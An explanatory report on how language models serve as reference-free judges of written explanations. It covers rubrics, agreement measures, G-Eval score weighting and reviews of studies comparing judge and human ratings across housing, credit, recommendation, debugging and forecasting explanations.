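# Language Models as Reference-Free Judges of Explanations, and the Effect of Contrastive Examples

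## What does it mean to judge an explanation without a reference?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write a growing share of the explanations that computers give people, such as why an application failed, why a film was recommended, or why a program crashed. Some of these explanations are wrong or useless, and there are far too many for people to check by hand. Developers and researchers therefore use a second language model, called a *judge*, to score each explanation, pass or fail it, or pick the better of two. Judging is *reference-free* when the judge has no correct explanation to compare the text with. This is usually the case for explanations, since hardly anyone writes down the correct one beforehand.

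*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) presents a constructed case in which a family in the United States applies for public housing and is refused. Gemma-4-12B, a small language model from Google, is given the housing rules and the application in its prompt and has to explain the decision. It gives one reason, that "the net family assets exceed the permitted limit of $100,000", cites the federal regulation, and adds that this bars admission whatever else is true of the family. Suppose a judge has to mark this explanation from 1 to 5. The text is clear, the regulation is the right one and the assets are over the limit. But the family also owns a home it could live in, which bars admission on its own under the same rules. The case is meant to show that a family can act on a true explanation, apply again and get a second refusal.

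A judge with a complete reference explanation, which names both the assets and the home, would notice the gap by comparing the two texts. Without that reference, the judge has to find the missing reason in the rules.

### Four kinds of explanation

In this report, an explanation is a written account of why an answer, prediction, recommendation or failure came about. Four kinds appear repeatedly in the research, and each must do something different to be good.

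The simplest kind of explanation gives reasons for an answer. For example, a model picks an option in a multiple-choice test of common sense and explains why. *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,500 explanations of this kind, some written by people and some by models. Five people rated each one on eight criteria, including whether the stated facts are true, how much new information the text adds and whether it shows why the other options are worse. The housing explanation is also of this kind, but it gives reasons for a decision instead of an answer.

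Other explanations put a classifier's arithmetic into prose. A bank's model may predict credit risk from a few facts about the applicant, and a method such as SHAP then assigns each fact a share of the prediction. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) gives an example in which the requested amount of 3,632 euros has a weight of +0.13 and the applicant's age of 22 has a weight of −0.12, with smaller negative weights for renting, the purpose of the loan and sex. One prose version lists these numbers in order. The other is a narrative in which the amount moves the assessment towards bad credit risk and the remaining facts move it back. The caption over the example describes a high-risk prediction, but both prose versions report good credit risk, a mismatch that nobody could catch from the prose alone.

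Recommendation messages are shorter, and they are meant to sell as well as explain. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix system that produces hundreds of thousands of them a week. A typical message calls a title a "funny, heartfelt holiday romance" and compares it to one the member already knows. The rating scales reflect both purposes. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), judges rated 989 explanations of film recommendations on transparency, perceived understanding and persuasiveness, meaning whether the text makes the reader want to watch the film. A message can score well on persuasiveness and badly on transparency and perceived understanding.

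A failure explanation is an account of why a program went wrong. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) want the explanation to connect a failing test with the code and conditions behind it, and to identify what would have to change for the failure to disappear. A fault in the code becomes visible only if the program runs the faulty part, reaches an incorrect state and carries that state through to its output. An explanation that stops at the error message leaves out most of this chain, which matters to whoever has to repair the program.

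### What the judge has to go on

Besides the explanation itself, a judge's prompt may contain up to four kinds of help. They are easy to confuse, so here they are for the housing case:

| | What it is | In the housing case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | A correct or model answer to the same item | An explanation of this refusal that names both the assets and the home |
| Source | The material the explanation must respect | The housing rules and the family's application |
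| Rubric | Written criteria for the mark | "Are the stated reasons true?" |
| Exemplar | An already judged item, different from the one at hand | Another family's refusal, its explanation and the mark it got |

"Reference-free" means only that the judge has no reference; it may have other material. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) counts an evaluation as reference-free if it goes by the intrinsic quality of the text or by its fit with the source. A judge given the full rulebook, a page of criteria and ten exemplars is still working without a reference. The exemplars contain correct verdicts, but on other families.

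A paper's terminology does not always show whether its judge uses a reference. The Netflix team uses "reference item" for the title the member already knows, and its judge receives data about that title and the recommended one. These data are source material, since they include no reference explanation. *From Issues to Insights* (2026) used a reference-based judge in the strict sense, which compared generated explanations of software with reference answers. The people who rated failure explanations for Porbeck and colleagues had a short description of the true root cause, so their ratings also relied on a reference.

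How well a judge evaluates explanations depends heavily on the rubric. Arunkumar V gave three judges 2,800 explanations of refusals, each with the case it explained. Most of the refusals had several independent reasons. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the judges gave 84 to 89% of the explanations a 4 or a 5, and these ratings were barely related to whether the explanation named a rule that had really applied. One of the judges, GPT-6 Luna, separated useful from useless explanations almost perfectly when asked instead whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed. For both questions it had the same source and no reference. A weaker judge, Qwen3.8-27B, did much worse on the second question, so a better rubric doesn't guarantee accurate judgments.

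Older automatic measures need a reference. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts the runs of words that a text shares with the reference, and ROUGE measures how much of the reference reappears in the text. Word overlap is a poor measure of explanations because the same thing can be explained well in many ways. "You own a home you could live in" and "your assets are above $100,000" are both true reasons for the same refusal, but they share almost no words. Changing the limit to $1,000,000 would make the second reason false but barely change its overlap with a reference. *From Issues to Insights* found that such measures marked down valid paraphrases and missed the difference between a file limit of 50MB and one of 500MB.

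Measures that compare an explanation's words with a reference correlate poorly with human ratings. In *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark of explanations about images, the best automatic measure reached a correlation of only 0.293 with human scores over 3,566 explanations. On one of its datasets, BLEU and ROUGE had no significant relation to the human scores, possibly because the explanations were more complex and could be worded in more ways. Clinciu (2021) found that measures that compare meanings instead of words do better, but they also need a reference. Cedro and Martens note that a reference rarely exists for explanations of a classifier's predictions.

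### Plausibility and faithfulness

A judge's high rating of an explanation could reflect its plausibility or its faithfulness. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reports what produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses an invented example to show how much the two can differ. A system explains its predictions by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation marks when the prediction is wrong. People make better decisions with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct predictions, even though none of the highlights accurately reports what the system did.

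Even a close reading of an explanation may not show whether it is faithful, meaning that it describes how the model reached its answer. Suppose two models are asked how many apples are left if someone starts with ten, eats three and collects five more. Both write 10 − 3 + 5 = 12. One calculated the answer, while the other took it from a similar question in its training data and then wrote steps to match. The second explanation is unfaithful, but a judge that reads only the text has no basis for marking the two differently because they are identical. The apple example comes from Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, who point out that with a real model it is unclear which of the two has happened. They also hold that a model has no direct access to its own reasoning, in which case letting it judge its own explanations would not help.

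Jacovi and Goldberg reached the same conclusion about human raters. If people understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness, they would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. A judge that matches human raters perfectly therefore, at best, measures plausibility as well as they do.

Sometimes the text alone suggests that an explanation doesn't give the model's actual reasons. If a model chooses answer (a) but its reasons argue for answer (b), those reasons can hardly have led it to (a). Brassard and colleagues had their raters record which answer each explanation supports to catch such mismatches. But reasons that support the chosen answer may still have had nothing to do with the model's choice.

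Testing faithfulness properly requires experimenting on the model. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) describes the usual approach of altering the input and checking whether the stated reasoning tracks the change in the output. For example, if a model attributes a refusal to low income, a tester can raise the income and see whether the decision changes. Even this test is indirect, and different tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree about the same model. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats this as an open problem.

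The housing case is easier than most because the decision came from written rules, which anyone can run to determine whether a stated reason applied. The credit example falls in between, because a judge with the SHAP weights can check the prose against them, but the weights only approximate what the classifier did. Some papers also use "faithfulness" differently. In *C2-Faith* (2026), it means that the written reasoning supports its answer, which a judge can in principle check from the text.

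### How to measure agreement with people

A judge of plausibility is good if its scores match the scores people give, and there are several ways to measure this agreement.

*Spearman correlation* compares two rankings. It is 1 if the judge and people put the explanations in the same order, 0 if the two orders have no consistent relation, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. It does not depend on how high or low the marks are overall.

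*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two raters on labels such as pass and fail. It takes the share of items on which they agree and corrects for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater says "pass". A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. This correction matters in the study of failure explanations, where the human raters passed 90.3% of the explanations on whether they gave usable next steps. Grok-4.1-fast, one of the judges, passed all of them, so it agreed with 90.3% of the human labels but had a kappa of zero.

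*Krippendorff's alpha* is similar but measures disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for both scores and labels and for any number of raters, which is why *Tiny Moves* (2026) uses it to compare two human experts with each other and with a judge. The agreement between the experts is useful to know because a judge can hardly be expected to agree with people much more than they agree with each other.

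*Sensitivity* and *specificity* treat the human verdict as correct. Sensitivity is the share of good texts that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad texts that it rejects. The Netflix team gives specificity three times the weight of sensitivity when it tunes its judges, because a bad message that passes reaches members, while the system can rewrite or drop a good message that the judge rejects.

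These measures can give very different impressions of the same judge. Here are five invented explanations with marks from 1 to 5 and a pass mark of 4:

| Explanation | People's mark | Judge's mark | People's verdict | Judge's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 3 | fail | fail |
| B | 2 | 4 | fail | pass |
| C | 3 | 4 | fail | pass |
| D | 4 | 5 | pass | pass |
| E | 5 | 5 | pass | pass |

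The judge never ranks a worse explanation above a better one. It gives B and C the same mark, and also D and E, and its marks have a Spearman correlation of about 0.95 with people's. But its average mark is 4.2, compared with 3.0 for people, and it passes four explanations where people pass two.

Judge and people give the same verdict on A, D and E, which is 60% agreement. The judge passes 80% of the items and people pass 40%, so by luck alone they would both pass an item 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.4) and both fail it 12% of the time (0.2 × 0.6), or 44% together. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

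(0.60 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) ≈ 0.29

Alpha for the same verdicts is 0.25. Sensitivity is perfect, at two out of two, while specificity is one out of three.

A kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 is usually called "fair", and *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) follows this convention. Most of the judges in that study reached fair agreement with a legal expert in at least some settings, but with only 30 documents, the confidence intervals showed that the scores were not reliable, so five items would be far too few in practice.

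The invented judge is nearly as good as the people at sorting drafts from worst to best. It is poor at deciding which drafts to accept, because it passes two of the three bad explanations. This is due to leniency, a tendency to mark more generously than people do. In this case, setting the pass mark at 5 for the judge and 4 for the people would make their verdicts agree on all five explanations.

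## How does a language model turn an explanation into a score?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a program picks the most likely one or draws one at random according to those probabilities. A judge's score is one of these tokens. If a judge gives the housing explanation a 4, "4" was a likely continuation of the whole prompt, so the score depends heavily on the prompt's wording.

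### The parts of the prompt

Most judge prompts contain a task, a criterion, a scale, the source, the text to judge and instructions for the output. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) used a prompt of this kind for news summaries. It casts the model as a careful evaluator, defines one quality such as coherence, supplies the article and the summary, and asks for a single number from 1 to 5. Here is an invented prompt along the same lines for the housing case, with simplified rules:

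A language model can score an explanation by following a prompt that defines a rating scale. For example, the prompt might state two rules for public housing, that a family's net assets must not exceed $100,000 and that the family must not own a home it could live in. It then describes a family that was refused housing, with net assets of $130,000 and a house fit to live in, and quotes the explanation for the refusal: "We refused your application because your net family assets exceed the permitted limit of $100,000." The model is told to mark the explanation for completeness only, from 1 to 5, where 5 means it names all the rules that barred the family, 3 means some of them, and 1 means none. The model is also told to check each rule against the application, then check whether the explanation names it, and end with a line that reads "Score:" followed by a whole number from 1 to 5.

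A judge that follows these instructions should give a 3, because the explanation leaves out the house. If the criterion were whether the stated reasons are true, the same explanation would deserve a 5. The descriptions of 1, 3 and 5 define those scores, but the range of the scale can also affect the results.

More detailed instructions can make a judge stricter without making it more accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models decide whether answers to difficult exam questions were right, with the correct answer in the prompt. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of the judges' errors consisted of accepting a wrong answer. With a long prompt, which added principles, a procedure and examples, that share fell to 52.4%. Accuracy hardly changed, so the judges accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones.

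### From the output to a number

A program then has to find the score in what the judge wrote. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* takes the first whole number from 1 to 5 and tries once more if there is none. This works when the judge writes only a number. If the judge reasons first, the same program could read "the explanation names 1 of the 2 rules" as a score of 1, so the housing prompt asks for a fixed last line. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had their judges return the score as JSON, a structured format that programs can read. *TrustJudge* (2025) has a judge briefly compare two answers and then give its verdict in square brackets as A, B, or C for a tie.

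Much less is known about what happens inside the model before it outputs a score. Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, planted small errors in news summaries, such as a swapped name or a wrong tense, and traced their effect through two small judge models, Themis and Prometheus, which each process text in 32 successive layers. To find which layers affected the rating, they copied internal values from a run on the clean summary into a run on the faulty one and measured how far the rating moved back toward the clean summary's. Early layers represented the error at the altered word, middle layers carried that information to the end of the prompt, and the rating formed only around layer 25 or 26.

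Themis tended to give a 2 for a swapped name and a 4 for a wrong tense, so its rating depended on the error. But Vasava and Jiang kept only the summaries whose rating had changed, which leaves out the errors the judges missed. They also planted no omissions, and the flaw in the housing explanation is an omission.

### Scores, comparisons and checks

The housing prompt is *pointwise*, meaning the judge scores one text alone. A *pairwise* judge chooses the better of two texts, and a judge can also pass or fail a text on each of several criteria.

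| Format | Question for the judge | What the user learns | What the user does not learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pointwise score | How complete is this explanation, from 1 to 5? | Roughly how good it is, on a scale that also applies to other explanations | What is wrong with it, or which of two explanations with a 4 is better |
| Pairwise choice | Which of these two explanations is more complete? | Which one to show | Whether either is good enough to show |
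| Pass/fail checks | Are the stated reasons true? Does the explanation name every reason? | Which requirement it fails | How badly it fails, or which of two passing explanations is better |

Pairwise choice suits small differences if the judge is strong enough. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested pairwise choice and separate scoring on RewardBench, a collection of paired chatbot answers with a known preference. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the better answer in 90.5% of pairs when it compared the answers directly and 88.0% when it scored them separately. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did better with separate scoring, identifying the better answer in 79.3% of pairs, compared with 74.2% for direct comparison.

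Direct comparison also makes a judge more easily swayed by irrelevant features. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added features that judges favor but that don't improve an answer. These flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% for separate scores. Pairwise judging also requires many more judgments for long lists. Ten explanations make 45 pairs, or 90 judgments if the judge sees each pair in both orders to offset any effect of order, whereas pointwise scoring takes ten.

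Pass/fail checks are the most useful format for repairing an explanation, but their wording can reveal part of the correct answer. "Does it mention the house?" would do this, and the judging would no longer be reference-free. Adding checks also makes a good explanation more likely to fail at least one. If a judge wrongly fails a good explanation 5% of the time on each of four independent checks, the explanation passes all four only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

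### G-Eval

In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced a widely used way to make pointwise scores less coarse. They had noticed that judges nearly always give whole numbers, even when the prompt asks for decimals, and that one number, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, often dominates. Many texts therefore get the same score even when some are slightly better than others.

G-Eval starts by giving the model the task and the criterion and having it write its own evaluation steps. For the coherence of a summary, these were to identify the article's main points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear order, and assign a score. The steps become part of the prompt for every text. The judge then fills in a form with nothing but a score, and G-Eval uses the probability of each possible score instead of only the likeliest one:

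score = sum of p(s) × s

Here s is a score on the scale and p(s) is the probability that the judge gives it. Suppose the probabilities for an explanation are 0.1 for a 3, 0.6 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 5. The result is 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2. A second explanation with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for the same scores gets 3.8. If the judge printed only its most likely score, both explanations would get a 4.

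On news summaries, G-Eval with GPT-4 reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, while the best version of ROUGE reached 0.205. Most of this came from GPT-4 itself, since simply asking it for a score reached 0.479. Removing the evaluation steps from the full method lowered the correlation to 0.500, and removing only the weighting lowered it to 0.502. The weighting helped the older GPT-3.5 more, raising its correlation from 0.346 to 0.401.

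Later evidence for the weighting is stronger. Wang and colleagues compared the weighted average with the most likely score in 120 combinations of model, format and test data, and the average was more accurate in 92. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's most likely scores were tied for 17% of the pairs. The weighted averages identified the better answer in 72% of those ties, so they often captured differences in quality that the most likely scores missed.

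### Averaging repeated scores

Users could not see GPT-4's token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues had it score each text 20 times and counted how often each score came up. If a text gets a 3 twice, a 4 twelve times and a 5 six times, the estimated probabilities are again 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Weighting the scores by these shares is the same as averaging the 20 scores, which anyone can do with any judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) averages two scores per answer.

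To see what averaging can and can't do, suppose that people would give the explanation a 3. Each of the judge's scores is then the sum of three parts:

judge's score = people's mark + bias + random noise

The judge's scores centre on 4.2 instead of 3, so the bias is 1.2. The noise in a single score has a standard deviation of 0.6, which is roughly how far a score typically falls from 4.2. Averaging k independent scores divides that standard deviation by the square root of k, reducing it to 0.3 with four scores and about 0.13 with twenty. Averaging more scores brings the result closer to 4.2 rather than 3, because every score has the same bias.

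Averaging makes ties rarer because an average can fall between whole numbers. Two scores can average 4.5, and the possible averages of twenty scores are only 0.05 apart. Averaging doesn't help if the program always picks the most likely token, because the judge will then normally give the same score each time.

A lenient judge can still put explanations in the right order, as in the earlier example with five marks. But a bias towards a certain style also distorts the order, even if the judge gives the same scores every time. Averaging scores from different models can help when their biases differ. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging three models cut the deviation from human ratings of sentiment and toxicity by 35 to 37%. But if all three models miss the house, averaging their scores won't correct the error.

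### G-Eval on explanations of forecasts

*From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) applied G-Eval to 660 explanations of forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. One example attributes about 12 kWh of a 175 kWh forecast to high use the week before and subtracts about 8 kWh for the time of year. The study used a factorial design, combining the options systematically to see which ones matter. It varied the forecasting model, the language model that wrote the explanation, its prompt, and whether it received each input's share of the forecast, calculated with SHAP or a similar method, LIME.

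Lukassen and colleagues had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, score every explanation from 1 to 5 on four criteria, then averaged the two models' scores. *Accuracy* is how well the explanation matches the data its writer received. *Lay relevancy* and *expert relevancy* are how useful it is to a person without technical training and to a machine-learning expert. *Helpfulness* is whether a lay reader can tell from it how close the forecast is likely to be. The prompts told the models to take the roles of lay reader and expert, and no actual lay readers or experts took part.

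The choice of writer made the largest difference:

| Writer | Accuracy | Lay relevancy | Expert relevancy | Helpfulness | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.71 | 4.72 | 4.45 | 4.78 | 4.66 |
| GPT-4o | 4.73 | 4.20 | 3.95 | 4.28 | 4.29 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.18 | 4.05 | 3.39 | 3.99 | 3.90 |

DeepSeek-R1 was both a judge and the highest-scoring writer. It scored about half a point higher than GPT-4o on three criteria but no higher on accuracy, which a judge can check most directly against the data. DeepSeek-R1 may write more useful explanations, or it may favour its own style when judging. There are no human ratings to settle this, and averaging its scores with GPT-4's would reduce such a preference but not remove it.

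SHAP and LIME improved only expert relevancy, from 3.78 to 3.97 with SHAP and 3.94 with LIME. They could do little to improve accuracy, because under the rubric judges should not penalise a writer for omitting information it never received. When no writer had SHAP or LIME values, explanations of SARIMAX, a classical statistical model whose coefficients a specialist can read directly, averaged 4.10, while those of XGBoost, a more opaque model, averaged 4.39. Lukassen and colleagues call this an "interpretability paradox", but the evidence comes from three weeks of data from one household.

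They also conclude that telling the writer to think step by step makes its explanations worse. But the comparison is uneven, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations for every prompt except the step-by-step ones. When the judges ranked all eight prompts on matched sets, which could include only explanations by GPT-4o and Llama, the plain step-by-step prompt rose from sixth place to third, just ahead of the simplest prompt. The step-by-step prompt with worked examples still came second to last.

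### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

A model writes from left to right, so a judge's reasoning can affect its score only if the reasoning comes first. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation*, found that ChatGPT's ratings consistently correlated better with human ratings when it was asked to explain them. Later results are mixed, and none of the experiments below had models judge explanations.

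Reasoning can undo the benefit of weighting the scores. Wang and colleagues found that a judge that first writes a short justification commits to one line of argument and then puts nearly all the probability on one score. Leaving out the reasoning improved results in 30 of 40 cases when judges scored answers using the weighted average. Small models did need reasoning to choose directly between two answers. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on one set of chatbot answers fell from 75.4% to 33.4%.

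The effect of removing a judge's written reasoning also depends on how hard the comparison is. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, removing it generally made judges less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest stayed about as consistent or improved slightly. Users also need accuracy, since a judge can be consistently wrong.

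In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the same small Qwen3 models as judges with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning helped most with mathematics and code, where the judge has to check intermediate steps. On knowledge and safety questions it added little and sometimes did harm, in some cases because the judge considered irrelevant factors. Checking the housing explanation against the rules is more like checking a calculation, so reasoning probably helps more there than it would in scoring clarity.

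Many current models also let the user set how much they reason. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), where judges assessed the steps of AI agents operating a computer, more reasoning mostly brought the judges closer to human labels, although they sometimes did better with no reasoning than with a little. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that reducing reasoning from the default to a low setting changed neither the accuracy of their ten judges nor the kind of errors they made. But those judges were given the correct answer, and a judge that has to find a missing reason in the rules has more to work out.

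## How closely do judges agree with people about explanations?

Judges agree with people most on questions where people agree with each other, such as which answer an explanation supports. They do worse on matters of taste, such as whether an explanation is too long. Most of the studies are small, though, and some of the best-looking results come from tests that a poor judge could pass.

### Eight criteria for the same explanations

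The largest comparison comes from Brassard and colleagues' 2024 data set, ACORN. One of its questions asks what woke a woman up, the sleeping pills she took or her husband's snoring. An explanation by GPT-3.5 picks the pills as "a direct cause of awakening". The raters gave it one star out of five, but marked it as well written and as contrastive, since it compares the two answers. An explanation can therefore do well on one criterion and very badly on another.

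Each explanation's five raters came from a pool of 28 people whom the researchers had picked from about 700 applicants. The judges received the raters' guidelines word for word, and Brassard and colleagues compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of the five people. GPT-4o's average Spearman correlation was 0.72, but it varied a great deal between criteria:

| Criterion | People with each other (alpha) | GPT-4o with the majority (Spearman) |
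| --- | --- | --- |
| Which answer the explanation supports | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Contrast between the answers | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Overall quality | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| New information | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Unnecessary information | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Truth of the stated facts | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Quality of the writing | 0.37 | 0.61 |

The two columns use different measures, so only the order of the criteria can be compared. The four criteria on which people agree most with each other are also the four on which GPT-4o agrees most with people. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, did better than GPT-4o on contrast (0.93) and unnecessary information (0.54).

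Contrast was easy to judge in this data set. People marked at least 95% of the explanations as contrastive in three of the eight sources and at most 2% in the other five. Unnecessary information is harder to judge because a rater has to decide how much information is enough. The low agreement on truth is more surprising, since raters can check facts. Agreement may be low because people marked only 4% of the explanations as false, which leaves few clear cases to agree about.

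GPT-4o works well as one of five raters. When it replaced a randomly chosen person, the average alpha rose slightly, from 0.570 to 0.587. But adding another person helped more than adding a model. Votes by two people and a model correlated at 0.83 with the verdicts of all five people, while votes by three people correlated at 0.89. Adding a model to three people's votes made no difference or made the result slightly worse.

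This comparison probably overstates how much more a person adds than the model, because the third person had also voted in the five-person verdict and the model had not. Brassard and colleagues recommend using models during development and to filter explanations, but leaving the final evaluation to people.

### How human disagreement limits agreement with a judge

When people disagree about an explanation, no judge can match all of them. If eight of twelve raters find an explanation brief enough and four do not, a judge that gives one verdict matches at most eight of the twelve, or 67%.

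Comparing the judge with a majority vote removes part of this problem. Suppose a criterion has a right answer and each rater finds it 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two raters then give the same verdict 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A perfect judge matches a single rater 80% of the time, but matches the majority of five raters about 94% of the time because the raters' mistakes tend to cancel out. A judge can therefore agree with a majority much more closely than the raters agree with each other.

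In *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (Ashok, Williams et al., 2025), models had to explain how a piece of background information should change a forecast. For example, if a restaurant expects three times its usual orders on Valentine's Day evening, an explanation that says orders will double is faulty. Fifteen people, in groups of five, judged whether each of 60 explanations contained the key points of a correct one. Individual raters agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.50, while the judges GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each reached 0.81 with the human majority, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.84. A vote of all three judges matched the human majority on 59 of the 60 explanations.

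For these results, both the people and the judges had the correct explanation and only had to decide whether two short texts made the same points. This is much easier than reference-free judging, which requires working out from the background information what the forecast should do.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, report results with and without a reference. A circuit is a group of components in a neural network that together carry out a task. The researchers used small networks whose circuits they already understood, and had AI agents describe each component and the whole task, then plan experiments to test their own ideas. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro judged these descriptions and plans. For each item, the researchers compared the lower of the two judges' scores with the lower of two people's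 scores.

| What they scored | Items | Reference | People with each other (kappa) | Judges with people (kappa) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptions of components | 110 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Descriptions of tasks | 62 | Yes | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Plans for experiments | 110 | No | 0.46 | 0.48 |

One circuit computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". An agent wrote that one of its components attends mainly to the positions with an "x" and turns them into a running fraction. The component actually attends equally to all earlier positions, so the description received half credit. A judge can find this mistake by comparing the agent's description with the correct one, but without the correct one, the agent's description sounds just as plausible.

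Judges agreed with people much less about the plans, but people agreed with each other no better than they agreed with the judges. The missing reference may have hurt the judges, or it may be hard for anyone to decide whether an experiment fully tests an idea. These figures cannot distinguish between the two possibilities. On a smaller set of 68 plans, kappa between a single judge and a single person ranged from 0.23 to 0.59, depending on the pair.

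### High agreement without bad explanations

Porbeck and colleagues' study of failure explanations seems at first to show that judges agree well with people even when human raters are divided. Gpt-5-mini wrote 24 explanations, three for each of eight faults. Twelve people with a background in software passed or failed each explanation on four criteria, and then three models did the same: gpt-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast. Porbeck and colleagues conclude that judges are a reliable substitute for people on causal content and next steps, but less so on brevity.

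| Criterion | People's pass rate | Judges' pass rate | Judges' agreement with people | Highest possible agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifies the problem | 91.0% | 92.5% | 86.2% | 91.0% |
| Explains the causes clearly | 78.1% | 93.4% | 74.3% | 78.1% |
| Gives usable next steps | 90.3% | 95.6% | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| Is brief enough | 58.3% | 90.3% | 57.9% | 66.7% |

The judges' figures are averages over the three models. A program that passed every explanation without reading it would agree with people whenever they passed one. On all four criteria, that would be more often than the judges agreed with people on average. The same problem gave Grok-4.1-fast a kappa of zero in the earlier example.

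The last column gives the average share of raters on the majority side of each explanation, which is the highest agreement that any fixed set of verdicts can reach. For the first three criteria, it equals people's pass rate. This can only happen if at least half of the raters passed each of the 24 explanations, so the sample contained none that most people rejected for its causal content or its next steps. The study therefore could not test whether the judges would catch such an explanation, which is the ability that matters most for a system such as Netflix's.

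Brevity is the only one of the four criteria on which most people rejected some explanations, and the judges were far too generous on it. People also found it the hardest criterion to judge, and the twelve raters did not all agree on any explanation. But their disagreement explains only part of the mismatch, since a judge could have matched up to 66.7% of their verdicts and the language models matched 57.9%.

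Porbeck and colleagues also found evidence that the scores are informative. They gave explanations to the model that had written them and asked it to repair the faulty program. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and three kinds of debugging information, repairs passed the failing test 89.1% of the time when the explanation scored in the top quarter and 34.1% of the time when it scored in the bottom quarter. Without an explanation, repairs passed 50.0% of the time, so low-scoring explanations may have hindered repair.

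Alternatively, some faults may have been easier, and the model both explained and repaired those better. The quarters mix all twelve faults, so they do not rule this out. The total score also includes reading level and the number of references to the code, which a program checks without a judge.

The scores are also hard to reconcile across the two parts of the study. In the comparison with people, gpt-5-mini's pass rates on its own explanations add up to about 3.5 points over four criteria. In the main experiment, its explanations from the same full set of debugging information averaged only 1.36 points over six criteria. Good agreement with people in a validation test may therefore be a poor guide to the scores a judge gives elsewhere.

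### Single explanations and averages

A judge that marks single explanations poorly can still be useful for comparing the models or methods that produce them, because averaging cancels some of its errors. In Khan and colleagues' study, people's marks for experimental plans were highest on average for GPT-5.4, followed by Gemini-3.1-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller Qwen model. The judges' averages gave the same order, even though their kappa on single plans was below 0.5. A developer could use such a judge to choose a model, but it isn't reliable enough to decide which plans to carry out.

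Comparing averages can also make a judge look better than it is. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate the output of five explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, from 1 to 7 on eight criteria. To check the ratings, they asked 48 people to rate explanations of predictions about whether one telephone customer would cancel. The main comparison used the average ratings of four text explanations on each of the eight criteria. Across these 32 averages, the judge's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.693 with people's.

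The correlation over all the ratings can be high even if the judge can't tell one explanation from another. This would happen if people and the judge both gave all four explanations about a 6 for clarity and a 3 for transparency. The correlations within each criterion are more informative. They range from 1.00 for simplicity and transparency to −0.89 for actionability, which is how much an explanation helps someone take the right next step. But there are only 24 ways to order four explanations, so a judge that ranked them at random would get a perfect correlation one time in 24. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call these separate correlations exploratory.

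Their study also compared the judge's marks for faithfulness with a test that doesn't rely on opinion. A program removes the inputs to a prediction, starting with those that SHAP or LIME ranks as most important, and measures how much the prediction changes. If the explanation is accurate, removing the top inputs should change the prediction a lot. The judge's marks were almost unrelated to the test results, with a correlation of −0.13.

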